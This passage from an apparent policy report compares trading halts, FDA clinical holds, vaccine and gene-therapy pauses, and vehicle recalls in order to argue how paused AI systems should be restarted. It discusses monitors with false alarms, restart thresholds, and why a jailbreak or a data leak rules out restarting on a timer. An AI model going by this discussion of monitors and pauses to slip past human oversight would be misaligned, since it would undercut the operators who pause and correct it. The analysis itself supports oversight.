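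*Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared real halts with "pseudohalts", periods without a halt matched for time of day, length and the size of the price move. On the first full trading day after a real halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day.

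Some of the volume and volatility after a halt may be due to news instead of the halt. An exchange might halt a stock because of a takeover announcement, which would cause heavy trading anyway. Matching on the size of the price move only partly controls for this. Lee and colleagues found that media coverage accounted for some of the volume and volatility.

Automatic pauses allow a cleaner test because a price movement triggers them, so nobody at the exchange has to judge the news. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) collected all 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange from June 2010 to June 2014 and kept the 195 that had enough trading around them to analyse. They compared these with 1,755 price moves of more than 5% in five minutes, in the same stocks and the same direction, from January 2009 to May 2010, before the pauses existed. They measured how trading changed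 over the two hours around each event and took the difference between the two groups as the effect of the pause.

Volatility was about twice as high after a pause as after a similar price move without one, and stayed higher for about 30 minutes. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, a cost to traders, was about 20% wider for the next hour. Hautsch and Horvath conclude that the pauses did not calm the market.

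Researchers did find benefits from the pauses. During a pause, traders placed orders against the direction of the price move, and more than half of those orders were still there when trading resumed. The prices implied by the orders also settled soon after the pause began, which suggests that collecting orders mattered more than pausing for the full five minutes. After 158 of the 195 pauses, the stock reached a price within an hour of reopening that held steady for at least ten minutes. After the other 37, about one in five, it did not.

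Orders placed during a pause could also mislead. When a fall in price had triggered the pause, these orders pointed to a recovery, but on average the price dropped back once trading resumed. This is only a tendency, because prices varied a lot from case to case. AI developers face a similar risk that a system will pass its offline tests and then fail with real users.

Other studies have had more favourable results. According to Hautsch and Horvath's review of earlier work, Zimmermann found that similar interruptions on the German exchange Xetra reduced uncertainty about prices. Brogaard and Roshak found that Nasdaq's pauses made extreme price moves smaller, although prices then adjusted too little.

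None of these studies compares automatic resumption with resumption by permission, the comparison that matters most here, but two of them allow a rough one. Officials had discretion over the halts that Lee and colleagues studied, which could last for hours, yet volatility afterwards was higher by a proportion broadly similar to that found after automatic halts. This gives no sign that human judgement produced a calmer restart, but the two studies cover different decades and exchanges and measure volatility over different periods.

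Volatility is also a poor guide to whether a restart was a mistake, because a company's share price ought to move if its main product has just failed. A second halt soon after the first is a better sign of a failed restart, but Hautsch and Horvath left out any pause that another pause followed within two hours. The exclusion was reasonable, since overlapping events would have confused their measurements, but it removed the cases in which automatic resumption failed most quickly.

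### Trading that speeds up as a halt nears

Traders also behave differently when they expect a pause. Someone who wants to sell and expects trading to stop has a reason to sell immediately, which pushes the price closer to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Hautsch and Horvath found signs that traders react to an approaching pause. Volatility was unusually high in the 30 minutes before a pause, compared with similar price moves before the rule existed. Trading volume began to climb about 20 minutes before. The gap between buying and selling prices was about 10% wider as early as 45 minutes before, which is odd timing for an effect that depends on traders seeing a halt coming. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the kinds of price moves that lead to a pause.

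Theory supports the magnet effect too. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen and co-authors model a market in which investors know that a large enough fall will stop trading. In their model, the breaker itself makes prices more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. China's experience is consistent with this. The country introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within days, after steep falls had triggered it. But without a comparison market, nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the breaker.

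An AI pause could have a magnet effect if users could see it coming. If an operator announces that a coding assistant will shut down for an hour whenever demand passes a certain level, customers may rush to submit their remaining jobs as demand approaches that level, and so cause the shutdown. A pause triggered by a data leak is different, because ordinary customers don't know about the leak and can't hurry to use the system before somebody finds it.

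### When the same thing stops again

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times. Exchange-traded funds and similar products, which hold baskets of assets but trade like single shares, accounted for 1,058 of the halts. Only 327 of these products stopped trading, more than three times each on average, while 80% never stopped. These counts come from an SEC staff note reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Among exchange-traded funds alone, 302 of 1,569 paused at least once, according to Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (2016).

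Halts repeated partly because a pause could not give traders the information they lacked. To price a fund, traders need to know what the shares inside it are worth, and many of those shares had not started trading. By 9:35, five minutes into the trading day, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists, according to the SEC staff's summary, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund of Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, even though all of those stocks opened on time.

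The restart rules made things worse. At the time, one major exchange kept reopening prices very close to the last trade, so a fund that had last traded in a panic reopened at a panic price, moved sharply towards its real value and halted again. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. Many of the halts therefore interrupted a recovery.

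The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the reopening rules had not worked, although the halting rules had. Exchanges used different methods to set a reopening price, and some kept waiting orders while others sent them back to brokers. The institute had an interest in blaming the exchanges instead of its members' funds, but the New York Stock Exchange also changed its reopening rules. The changes in its *Strengthening U.S. equity* include wider collars and automatic extensions when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance.

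Prices had mostly recovered by midday, but one financial adviser told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million in the first three minutes. He had placed orders to sell if prices fell by 15%, and some went through at a loss of 30%. Those clients did not get their money back when prices recovered, so even in a market, a few failed restarts can do permanent harm.

The market-wide breaker did not trip that morning, although the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell by 7.8%. The official index fell by only 5.2%, because it still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not opened. An AI monitor could fail in the same way if it counted complaints from a database that updated once a day.

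In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% circuit breaker halted the whole market on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, according to the broker Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* Trading resumed on schedule each time, although the cause of the fall remained. Without comparison days, these four halts can't show whether the breaker helped. Resuming before the cause is resolved is acceptable in a market, where falling prices may be an accurate response to bad news, but an AI system that restarted with its fault still present would go on harming people.

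### Alarms that stop too much

Sometimes the best way to improve a pause system is to have it trigger less often. Under the original 2010 rule, Nasdaq stocks paused 400 times in nearly three years. After Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace that rule in April 2013, Nasdaq stocks paused 1,113 times in about 15 months, and one stock paused at a rate of 107 times a year. Hautsch and Horvath think the new trigger was probably more sensitive to temporary price swings.

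The exchanges later corrected one source of unnecessary pauses. If a stock had no trades in its opening auction, its first price band of the day could be in the wrong place, so the exchanges changed how they set it. Hughes, an SEC economist, reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that pauses then fell by more than 75%. Calmer markets might explain some of the drop, but the improvement was largest in the first half hour of trading, when a better opening price should help most. Making restarts faster or stricter would not have corrected the misplaced bands.

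### Which AI pauses could end this way

The market evidence supports automatic resumption when the trouble is likely to be brief, nothing needs repair, and reopening produces information quickly and without much harm. A false anomaly alarm can meet all three conditions. Suppose monitoring software stops the broadband company's billing assistant because requests have tripled in an hour, and it turns out that customers are asking about their bills after a price rise. The surge will pass, and the assistant works properly. If staff keep watching after it restarts, they will soon see whether anything is wrong.

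The leaking assistant does not qualify, because it needs a repair, and any fault that remained after reopening would show up only by exposing someone else's data. A jailbreak does not qualify either, because people who know the method will still know it when the timer runs out. A timer is also unsuitable for a fault that causes harm slowly or invisibly, because a first day without apparent problems would be weak evidence that the fault was gone.

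Stock exchanges, too, may not know at first what kind of problem has halted trading in a stock. According to Hautsch and Horvath, Bhattacharya and Spiegel studied New York trading halts from 1974 to 1988 and found that prices kept moving in the same direction after halts caused by news, but reversed after halts caused by a temporary imbalance of orders. A rule-maker could use a second alarm to help distinguish between these cases.

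For the monitor whose alarms are false 98 times in 100, one alarm means a 2% chance of a real fault. This is below the 5% restart threshold used earlier, so the system can restart on a timer. Suppose a faulty system would set off the alarm again within a day 90% of the time, and a sound one 5% of the time. A second alarm that day then raises the chance of a fault to about 27%, and the system should stay off until someone has examined it. If the day passes without an alarm, the chance drops to about 0.2%.

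This works only if false alarms don't tend to recur. If a nightly backup sets off the monitor, a system with no fault might trigger it again half the time. A second alarm would then raise the chance of a fault to only 3.5%, and the operator would do better to fix the monitor, as the exchanges did with their opening price bands.

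## Clinical holds: drug-trial records on restart by permission

In the US, a new drug trial may begin if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, but a trial that the FDA has stopped may resume only with the agency's permission. The rules are in Title 21, part 312 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online as the eCFR.

### Starting on silence, restarting on permission

A sponsor, usually a drug company or a university, files an investigational new drug application before it gives an untested drug to people. If the sponsor hears nothing for 30 days after the FDA receives the application, it may start the trial. To prevent that, the FDA has to impose a clinical hold, which it can also do while a trial is running. The sponsor must then stop recruiting, and should take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

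To end a hold, the sponsor sends a "complete response" that addresses every problem the FDA listed. An FDA notice explains that a 1997 law requires the agency to reply in writing within 30 days. But if the agency misses that deadline, the trial stays on hold.

| Who stays silent for 30 days | After receiving what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | A new application | The trial may begin |
| FDA | A complete response to a hold | The trial stays off |
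| FDA | A new plan for an inactive application | Trials may resume |
| Sponsor | Notice that the FDA proposes to terminate the application | The FDA terminates it |

If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and after five more years it may terminate it. Until then, the sponsor can file a new plan and resume after 30 days if the FDA doesn't respond. That makes sense if the application became inactive because nobody was enrolling, but if it became inactive because of a hold, it seems to contradict the rule that only the FDA can end a hold. A cautious sponsor would assume that the old hold still applies, and the FDA could impose a new one. Anyone writing a similar rule for AI should say what happens to a pause that lasts for years.

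There are good reasons to treat a restart differently from a first start. In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days. Most new applications therefore have no defect that the FDA would act on, whereas a trial on hold has one the agency has already identified.

FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), the procedure for the centre that handles vaccines and gene therapies, tells staff to review every new application within 30 days and to contact the sponsor by then if they are imposing a hold. Silence from the FDA therefore normally means that someone has read the application and decided not to object. If an AI authority copied the 30-day rule without hiring the reviewers, its silence would be little evidence that anyone had read the application.

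Emergency research on patients who cannot give consent needs the FDA's written permission even to start for the first time, so the absence of an objection is not always enough. The customers of a billing assistant that leaks data have not agreed to the risk either, which is a reason to be wary of restarting it just because no one has objected.

### What the FDA must find and what the sponsor must fix

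The FDA may put an early trial on hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if their briefing document is misleading or incomplete. It may also do so if a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women because they could have children. For later trials, which test whether the drug works, the FDA may also impose a hold if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question.

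The FDA can also impose a hold because the application has too little information to assess the risks. The FDA has to make a finding before it can stop a trial, but it can base that finding on missing information, so the sponsor effectively bears the burden of showing from the start that the risk is acceptable. An AI authority with a similar power could pause the broadband company's assistant because the company could not explain the leak, without having to prove that the leak would recur.

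Unless participants are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. It can give the order by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days. At the biologics centre, the letter must also set out the steps the sponsor should take. This requirement comes close to the fixed standard that comes out best in Henry and Ottaviani's model, because the sponsor learns early what it has to do.

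The standard for lifting a hold can still change, since staff may continue the hold if they find new problems in the sponsor's response. Staff also decide whether a response is complete. An incomplete response does not start the 30-day period for a decision, but staff must tell the sponsor within 30 days that it is incomplete. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that after several rounds of questions "some trials never go off clinical hold".

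If a sponsor reports that it has stopped a trial for safety reasons and is investigating, the biologics centre may impose a hold without first trying to resolve the problem. The sponsor then needs permission to restart a trial that it chose to stop, which is the opposite of the lighter terms for voluntary pauses suggested earlier. This might discourage voluntary pauses, but a sponsor gains little by keeping quiet, because it must already report an unexpected death that the drug may have caused within seven days. Companies still stop their own trials. In 2026 Novartis paused eight trials of a cell therapy after three deaths, and Bristol Myers Squibb paused a rival programme as a precaution, according to Pinchbeck (2026), in *Industry Insights*. An AI law that converted voluntary pauses into official ones would probably need a similar reporting duty, or developers would have a reason to keep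 a suspect system running.

A hold can be partial. In December 2021, the FDA put a sickle-cell gene therapy from the company Bluebird on hold only for patients under 18, after one of them developed persistent anaemia. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that the cause was an underlying genetic condition, and that the hold ended with a procedure for screening later patients for it. Adults could still be treated during the year it lasted.

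Even a partial hold can seriously harm a drug's prospects. In September 2026 the FDA placed one on an epilepsy drug from Biohaven, and some analysts think the affected study is necessary for the drug's approval, according to *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug* (Alvarado, 2026). A hold can also extend beyond the drug that caused concern. In January 2026 the FDA stopped work on two Regenxbio gene therapies after one participant developed a tumour, BioWorld reported.

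A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask for reconsideration, meet the reviewers' managers and suggest that the FDA consult outside experts, but the FDA does not have to agree. At the biologics centre, the same division director decides whether to impose a hold and whether to lift it. In November 2019, Regenxbio went to court over an earlier hold, arguing that the FDA had given no reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, though the timing alone does not prove that the lawsuit was the reason.

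### How often holds happen and how long they last

More than half of the 125 applications held in 2013 became active within a year. Some of the other sponsors may have given up. The FDA objected most often to how the sponsor made the drug, then to clinical matters, and then to the animal safety data. Hold rates differed little between rare and common diseases, or between companies and researchers.

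Holds on cell and gene therapies more often follow an injury. Companies announced 33 of them between January 2020 and December 2022, most commonly after an adverse event or a patient's death. The FDA most often demanded a change to the protocol, the document that sets out how the trial will work. About 80% of these holds had ended by the time the count closed, after an average of 6.2 months.

CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) describes a larger sample, collected by Harish Venkatesh and Eunkoo Pacifici of the University of Southern California. The sample covers 94 holds on all kinds of drugs from January 2020 to January 2024. Clinical data led to 48 of the holds, manufacturing to 27, and laboratory or animal data to 19. The holds again lasted an average of 6.2 months, but the two samples probably overlap, so the matching average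 is only weak confirmation.

The average for the 33 holds also underestimates how long a new hold will last, because it leaves out the holds that had not ended. If those seven or so holds eventually lasted a year each, the average would rise to about 7.4 months.

The FDA's deadlines explain only part of the delay. The agency has up to 30 days to explain a hold and another 30 to answer a complete response, so a hold that ended after one response would include at most about two months of waiting for the agency. The other four months would be the sponsor's work or further rounds of questions. In a letter published by Rep. Guthrie's office (2023), members of Congress asked the FDA how many holds on cell and gene therapies it had lifted, and how long after a response it lifted them.

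The number of holds depends on the agency's practices as well as on the drugs. At the biologics centre, the share of new applications put on hold fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal year 2024. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, credited new internal practices and earlier communication with sponsors. According to Inside Health Policy (2025), Tull, Boehmer and colleagues found in *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* that a pilot programme from 2023 and 2024 reduced holds on gene therapies. They are current and former FDA officials assessing the agency's own programme, but the result fits the wider trend.

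These figures suggest that some earlier holds were avoidable. Pink Sheet reports a suspicion that FDA staff ask late questions to gain time because the 30-day limit is so short. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, also named workload as one cause of holds. A rule that treats silence as permission can therefore lead to more holds. A reviewer who has not finished by day 29 must either let the trial start or put it on hold, and officials who expect blame if the trial goes wrong will tend to choose the hold.

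### What the records leave out

The FDA does not routinely publish its holds, and the total is unclear. Pink Sheet, using agency data, counted 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal year 2022 and 115 at the biologics centre in calendar year 2022, or 495 together. A *Wall Street Journal* review quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) found 747 by mid-December 2022. The different time periods don't easily explain a gap this large, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions of a hold.

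Most public information about individual holds comes from listed companies, which have to tell their shareholders. The biologics centre's own figures show at least 70 holds on cell and gene therapies in each year from 2020 to 2022, or at least 210 in all, so the 33 announced holds are less than a sixth of the total. The restart rate for those 33 may be higher than the rate for all holds, because listed companies can often afford to keep working on a promising drug. Their average length may also be higher, if companies mostly announce the serious holds and settle the minor ones quietly. In March 2026 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, urged the FDA to disclose which experimental products it is reviewing, which would make it easier to publish hold letters too.

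Restart rates also depend on what counts as a suspension. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China*, which covers 2013 to 2019, counts trials that stopped for lack of benefit as well as those that stopped over safety. Nobody has much reason to restart a trial of a drug that does not work, so a restart rate for the combined group would be a poor guide to what happens after safety holds.

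The largest gap in these records is that they cover holds and restarts but not how often restarted trials went on to harm people. The 80% figure is therefore a restart rate and can't show whether the FDA was usually right to give permission.

Single cases are also hard to judge. In January 2022 the FDA placed a partial hold on trials that combined Gilead's cancer drug magrolimab with an older drug, and lifted it that April. In February 2024 Gilead ended a late-stage leukaemia trial of magrolimab because patients were not benefiting and had a higher risk of death. The FDA then put the drug's leukaemia trials on hold again. Lifting the first hold may still have been reasonable, since doctors needed a large trial to discover the risk.

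### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine, April 2021

Clinical holds apply to experimental treatments. For products already in use, regulators often start by asking for a pause, as they did with Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine.

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the vaccine nationwide. About 6.8 million Americans had received it. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and one had died. The recommendation had no end date and was not binding, but states and pharmacies followed it.

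The CDC's committee of outside vaccine experts met the next day and put off a vote because it wanted more data, so the pause continued. By 23 April the agencies knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal, among nearly 8 million people. All 15 were women, and 13 were under 50. The committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination for all adults, and the agencies ended the pause that day.

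The vaccine was unchanged, and the case for resuming its use was that it would prevent more harm than it caused. The CDC estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would cause about seven of these clotting cases and prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. For women aged 50 and over, it estimated that the same number of doses would cause one clotting case and prevent 394 deaths. In the notation used earlier, p was 1 because the hazard was certainly still there, but H was smaller than C.

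The pause had also reduced H. Doctors learned to look for the condition and to avoid treating it with heparin, a common clot drug that could make it worse. The agencies added a warning for patients. A ten-day pause can be worthwhile without a repair if people use the time to learn how to limit the harm.

The wait did fairly little harm to most people, because two other vaccines were available and Johnson & Johnson's had supplied less than 5% of US doses. It did more harm to people who were unlikely to return for a second dose, such as many of those living in homeless shelters. Some of them probably went unvaccinated, but it is hard to say how many. Demand for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine stayed weak afterwards, perhaps because of the pause or the clots themselves.

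Here the authorities did measure harm after the restart. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 clotting cases and nine deaths, including those from before the pause. In May 2022 it restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. Other vaccines were plentiful by then, so going without this one mattered much less than it had in April 2021.

An earlier warning came in October 2020, when Johnson & Johnson paused the vaccine's main trial for about 11 days after a volunteer fell ill. The trial resumed when the company and the trial's independent safety board found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible. The volunteer, a 25-year-old man, had the same rare combination of a clot in the brain's veins and low platelets, but nobody could rule out coincidence from a single case. Someone investigating one leaked invoice may be unable to rule it out either.

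### Elevidys, July 2025

Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The FDA first approved it in June 2023. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had already been through a two-month clinical hold in 2018.

In March and June 2025 Sarepta announced that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. In June it stopped shipping the drug for patients who could not walk. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had also died of liver failure in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy, which uses the same type of virus to deliver genes.

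On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused, saying it had seen no new safety problem in patients who could still walk. It agreed on 21 July and stopped shipping at the end of the next day. The FDA could order Sarepta's trials to stop, and put several on hold, but it relied on a request to stop shipments of the approved product. If Sarepta had kept refusing, the agency would have had to consider a stronger step, such as suspending the product's licence.

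The FDA was also investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. On 28 July it announced that the treatment had not caused his death, and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk, the group in which the treatment had no confirmed link to a death. Shipments for patients who could not walk remained paused. The distinction had some medical logic, because patients who have stopped walking tend to be older and heavier and therefore receive more of the virus.

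The main weakness of this restart was that the FDA had not said in advance what evidence would end the full pause. The agency was also under heavy pressure from families and politicians. Vinay Prasad, who ran the biologics centre, left the day after the announcement and returned within two weeks. Inside Health Policy describes a major controversy for the centre. The decision may well have been correct, but published criteria would have made it easier to tell how much it was influenced by evidence rather than pressure.

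The six-day interruption probably did little harm to most patients who could walk. A pause of several months could have done serious harm, because the disease gets worse and lost muscle does not come back. For patients who could not walk, the pause became open-ended. In November 2025 the FDA ended the treatment's approval for them, added its most prominent type of warning to the label about liver damage, and required Sarepta to run a follow-up study.

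### How far the comparison holds for AI

Default-off is easier to accept for a trial with a few dozen participants than for a widely used AI model. The vaccine and Elevidys are closer to the AI case. Regulators restored them, at least in part, after ten and six days respectively, compared with about six months for an announced clinical hold. Two prominent cases are not much evidence, but they suggest that restart by permission can be quick when many people are waiting and officials give the case priority. Approval might take much longer for a less prominent AI product.

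A drug trial also has a protocol that defines what doctors will measure, and the sponsor has to report serious harm by a deadline. With an AI system, nobody may have decided beforehand what counts as a failure. But a developer may have a log of every conversation, whereas the FDA and CDC had to rely heavily on doctors to recognise and report a rare illness. After a leak, the broadband company could use the pause to search its logs for other customers who received the wrong invoice, without exposing anyone to the fault.

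The FDA's staffing is the hardest part of its process to copy. A single application at its biologics centre involves a project manager, specialist reviewers, a branch chief and a division director, and even there workload has contributed to holds. An AI authority with a handful of technical staff could adopt the FDA's deadlines and then miss them, and under a default-off rule users would be without the system during the delay.

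Thirty days is also a long time for a widely used system to wait. For the assistant that costs 10 million dollars for each week it is off, a 30-day wait for an answer costs about 43 million dollars. A five-day wait, the limit in the AI Kill Switch Act, costs about 7 million.

The FDA is now trying to do more of its review work before the 30-day review period starts. It formally announced a pilot programme on 15 September 2026, according to Wu (2026) in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*. Sponsors would submit parts of a new application as they finish them and get comments on each, and the 30-day period would begin when the last part arrived. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* notes that the review period would stay much the same.

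The pilot is for first starts, but the method would suit AI restarts. A developer could send its explanation of the fault on day 3, its test plan on day 5 and its results on day 12. The authority could then object to a bad test plan before the developer spent a week carrying it out, and by day 12 would have only the results left to check. The authority should also have to say within a day or two whether anything is missing. Otherwise a developer could wait a month to learn that its response was incomplete, as a drug sponsor can now.

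## Recalls and groundings: case histories of return to service

Some US regulators let a company decide whether its repair of a defective product is good enough, while others keep the product out of use until an official approves the repair.

### Who approves the repair

A carmaker that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, and start a recall. Teslarati, an electric-car news site, quoted a letter in which NHTSA reminded Tesla of this duty. The carmaker designs its own remedy, describes it in a filing and releases it without needing NHTSA's approval.

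If NHTSA finds a defect and the company will not recall the cars, the agency convenes a panel to decide whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. The company can refuse a forced recall and make the government prove its case in court. In 1987 the government lost such a case against General Motors over brakes that it said made about 1.1 million cars prone to skid. NHTSA can also open a "recall query" if it suspects that a remedy has not worked.

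Owners may keep driving a recalled car while they wait for the repair, so a recall does not pause cars already on the road. A state can go further, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits. Dealers, however, may not sell a new car under recall until someone has repaired it, though no official has to approve the repair. This rule therefore falls between automatic resumption and affirmative approval.

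The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which covers toys, appliances and thousands of other goods, negotiates a corrective action plan with the company, offering owners a refund, a replacement or a repair. Selling a product under an announced recall is illegal, so a company that wants to sell it again needs a repair that the commission's staff will accept. Peloton stopped selling one of its treadmills in May 2021 because the touchscreen could fall off, and resumed that August with a repair the commission had approved. Under the commission's "Fast Track" program, the staff make no preliminary finding that a product is hazardous if the company reports the problem and starts a recall within 20 working days. This resembles the lighter terms suggested earlier for voluntary pauses.

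The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the strictest rule. An aircraft it has grounded cannot fly again until the FAA has set conditions for its return to service and those conditions have been met.

| Product | Who designs the repair | Who must accept it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled car on the road | Carmaker | Nobody | Stays in use |
| Recalled new car at a dealer | Carmaker | Nobody | Stays unsold |
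| Recalled consumer product | Company | CPSC staff | Stays off sale, though owners may keep using it |
| Grounded aircraft | Manufacturer | FAA | Stays grounded |

### Repairs that miss some products, and repairs that fail

Many recalled products never get repaired. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that about a quarter of recalled cars go unrepaired. At a CPSC workshop in 2017, staff reported that companies had corrected 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those already in people's homes. Most of the corrected goods were still in warehouses and shops.

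Recalls done by software update reach a much larger share of products. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) tracks Tesla's December 2023 recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance system, which Tesla fixed with an update sent over the internet. The update had reached 90% of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once. If people have downloaded the model and run their own copies, the developer has much the same problem as a toy company trying to find its customers.

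A repair can also fail even when every product receives it. In November 2020 General Motors recalled about 69,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars because their batteries could catch fire, and told owners to limit charging to 90%. The following spring it offered software to detect faulty batteries and lifted the limit on cars that passed. By July two repaired cars had caught fire, and GM began replacing batteries instead. The 90% limit was in effect a partial pause, and GM ended it based on its own test.

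Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone failed twice for different reasons. Samsung recalled it in September 2016 after batteries caught fire, and gave customers replacement phones with batteries from another supplier. Some of those caught fire too, and Samsung discontinued the phone in October. It later reported that the original batteries had a design flaw that bent the electrodes at one corner, while the replacements had welding defects. An AI developer that replaces a faulty model could likewise introduce a different fault, so it has to test the new model for more than the original problem.

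A remedy from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, may have failed more recently. Its cars had been slowing or stopping for school buses with flashing red lights and then driving past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, before it formally filed the recall on 10 December. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update.

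NHTSA began investigating only a month before the update and continued for about a year after it, so most of the violations would probably have come after the update even if it had made them much rarer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. To tell whether the update helped, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after it.

Waymo has also issued recalls over road closures. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled 4,488 after cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. It had no final fix yet, so it kept the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It is unclear whether the June remedy failed.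 Keeping the cars off freeways is a sensible partial pause, which Waymo can presumably end when it decides that its own fix is ready.

There seems to be no official figure for how often remedies fail. Judging by NHTSA's reference numbers, the school-bus query was only the sixth the agency had opened in 2026. The US has roughly a thousand vehicle recalls a year, so the agency appears to question fewer than 1% of remedies. The failure rate is probably higher, because some companies repeat a recall without a query, as GM did, and some failures go unnoticed.

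### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates a Tesla, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because it had too little data or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 111, the car left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering. In the remaining 145, the car left the road on a slippery surface. At least 13 of the crashes killed someone.

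NHTSA concluded that Autopilot invited too much confidence and did too little to keep drivers attentive. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, filed on 12 December 2023, Tesla said that it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. Tesla was still in charge of designing the remedy.

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and began sending out the remedy, a software update, at about the time it filed the recall. The update made warnings larger and monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on. It also suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but other drivers could use it throughout the recall.

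On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and, the same day, opened a query into the remedy. It gave its reasons in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) and in a letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

- Cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes of the kinds it had investigated.
- When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
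- One part of the remedy, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, was optional for existing owners. Drivers could turn it off again, even while driving.
- Tesla had since changed the sensitivity of another part, the extra monitoring after Autopilot comes on.
- Tesla had also released an update to reduce crashes on wet roads, a problem NHTSA had pointed out to it, without including that update in the recall.

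The 20 crashes are weaker evidence than they look, since two million cars drive many miles and the update might have prevented other crashes. NHTSA evidently saw this problem, because it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had ever calculated how many crashes each change would prevent. An approver under a default-off rule could have asked that second question before the update went out. The camera test is better evidence, though it covers only one situation.

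Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with". Tesla's motives are hard to know from outside, but a company that can choose its own remedy and believes there is no defect has an incentive to choose a cheap fix that leaves the product as popular as before.

By late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA had apparently not announced whether the remedy was adequate, though nearly every car had received it by then. The agency has closed other Tesla cases. In April 2026 it ended an investigation of a feature for moving the car remotely, after several software updates, because the incidents were few and minor (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). In June it closed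 an investigation of power steering, citing a recall (Quartz, 2026).

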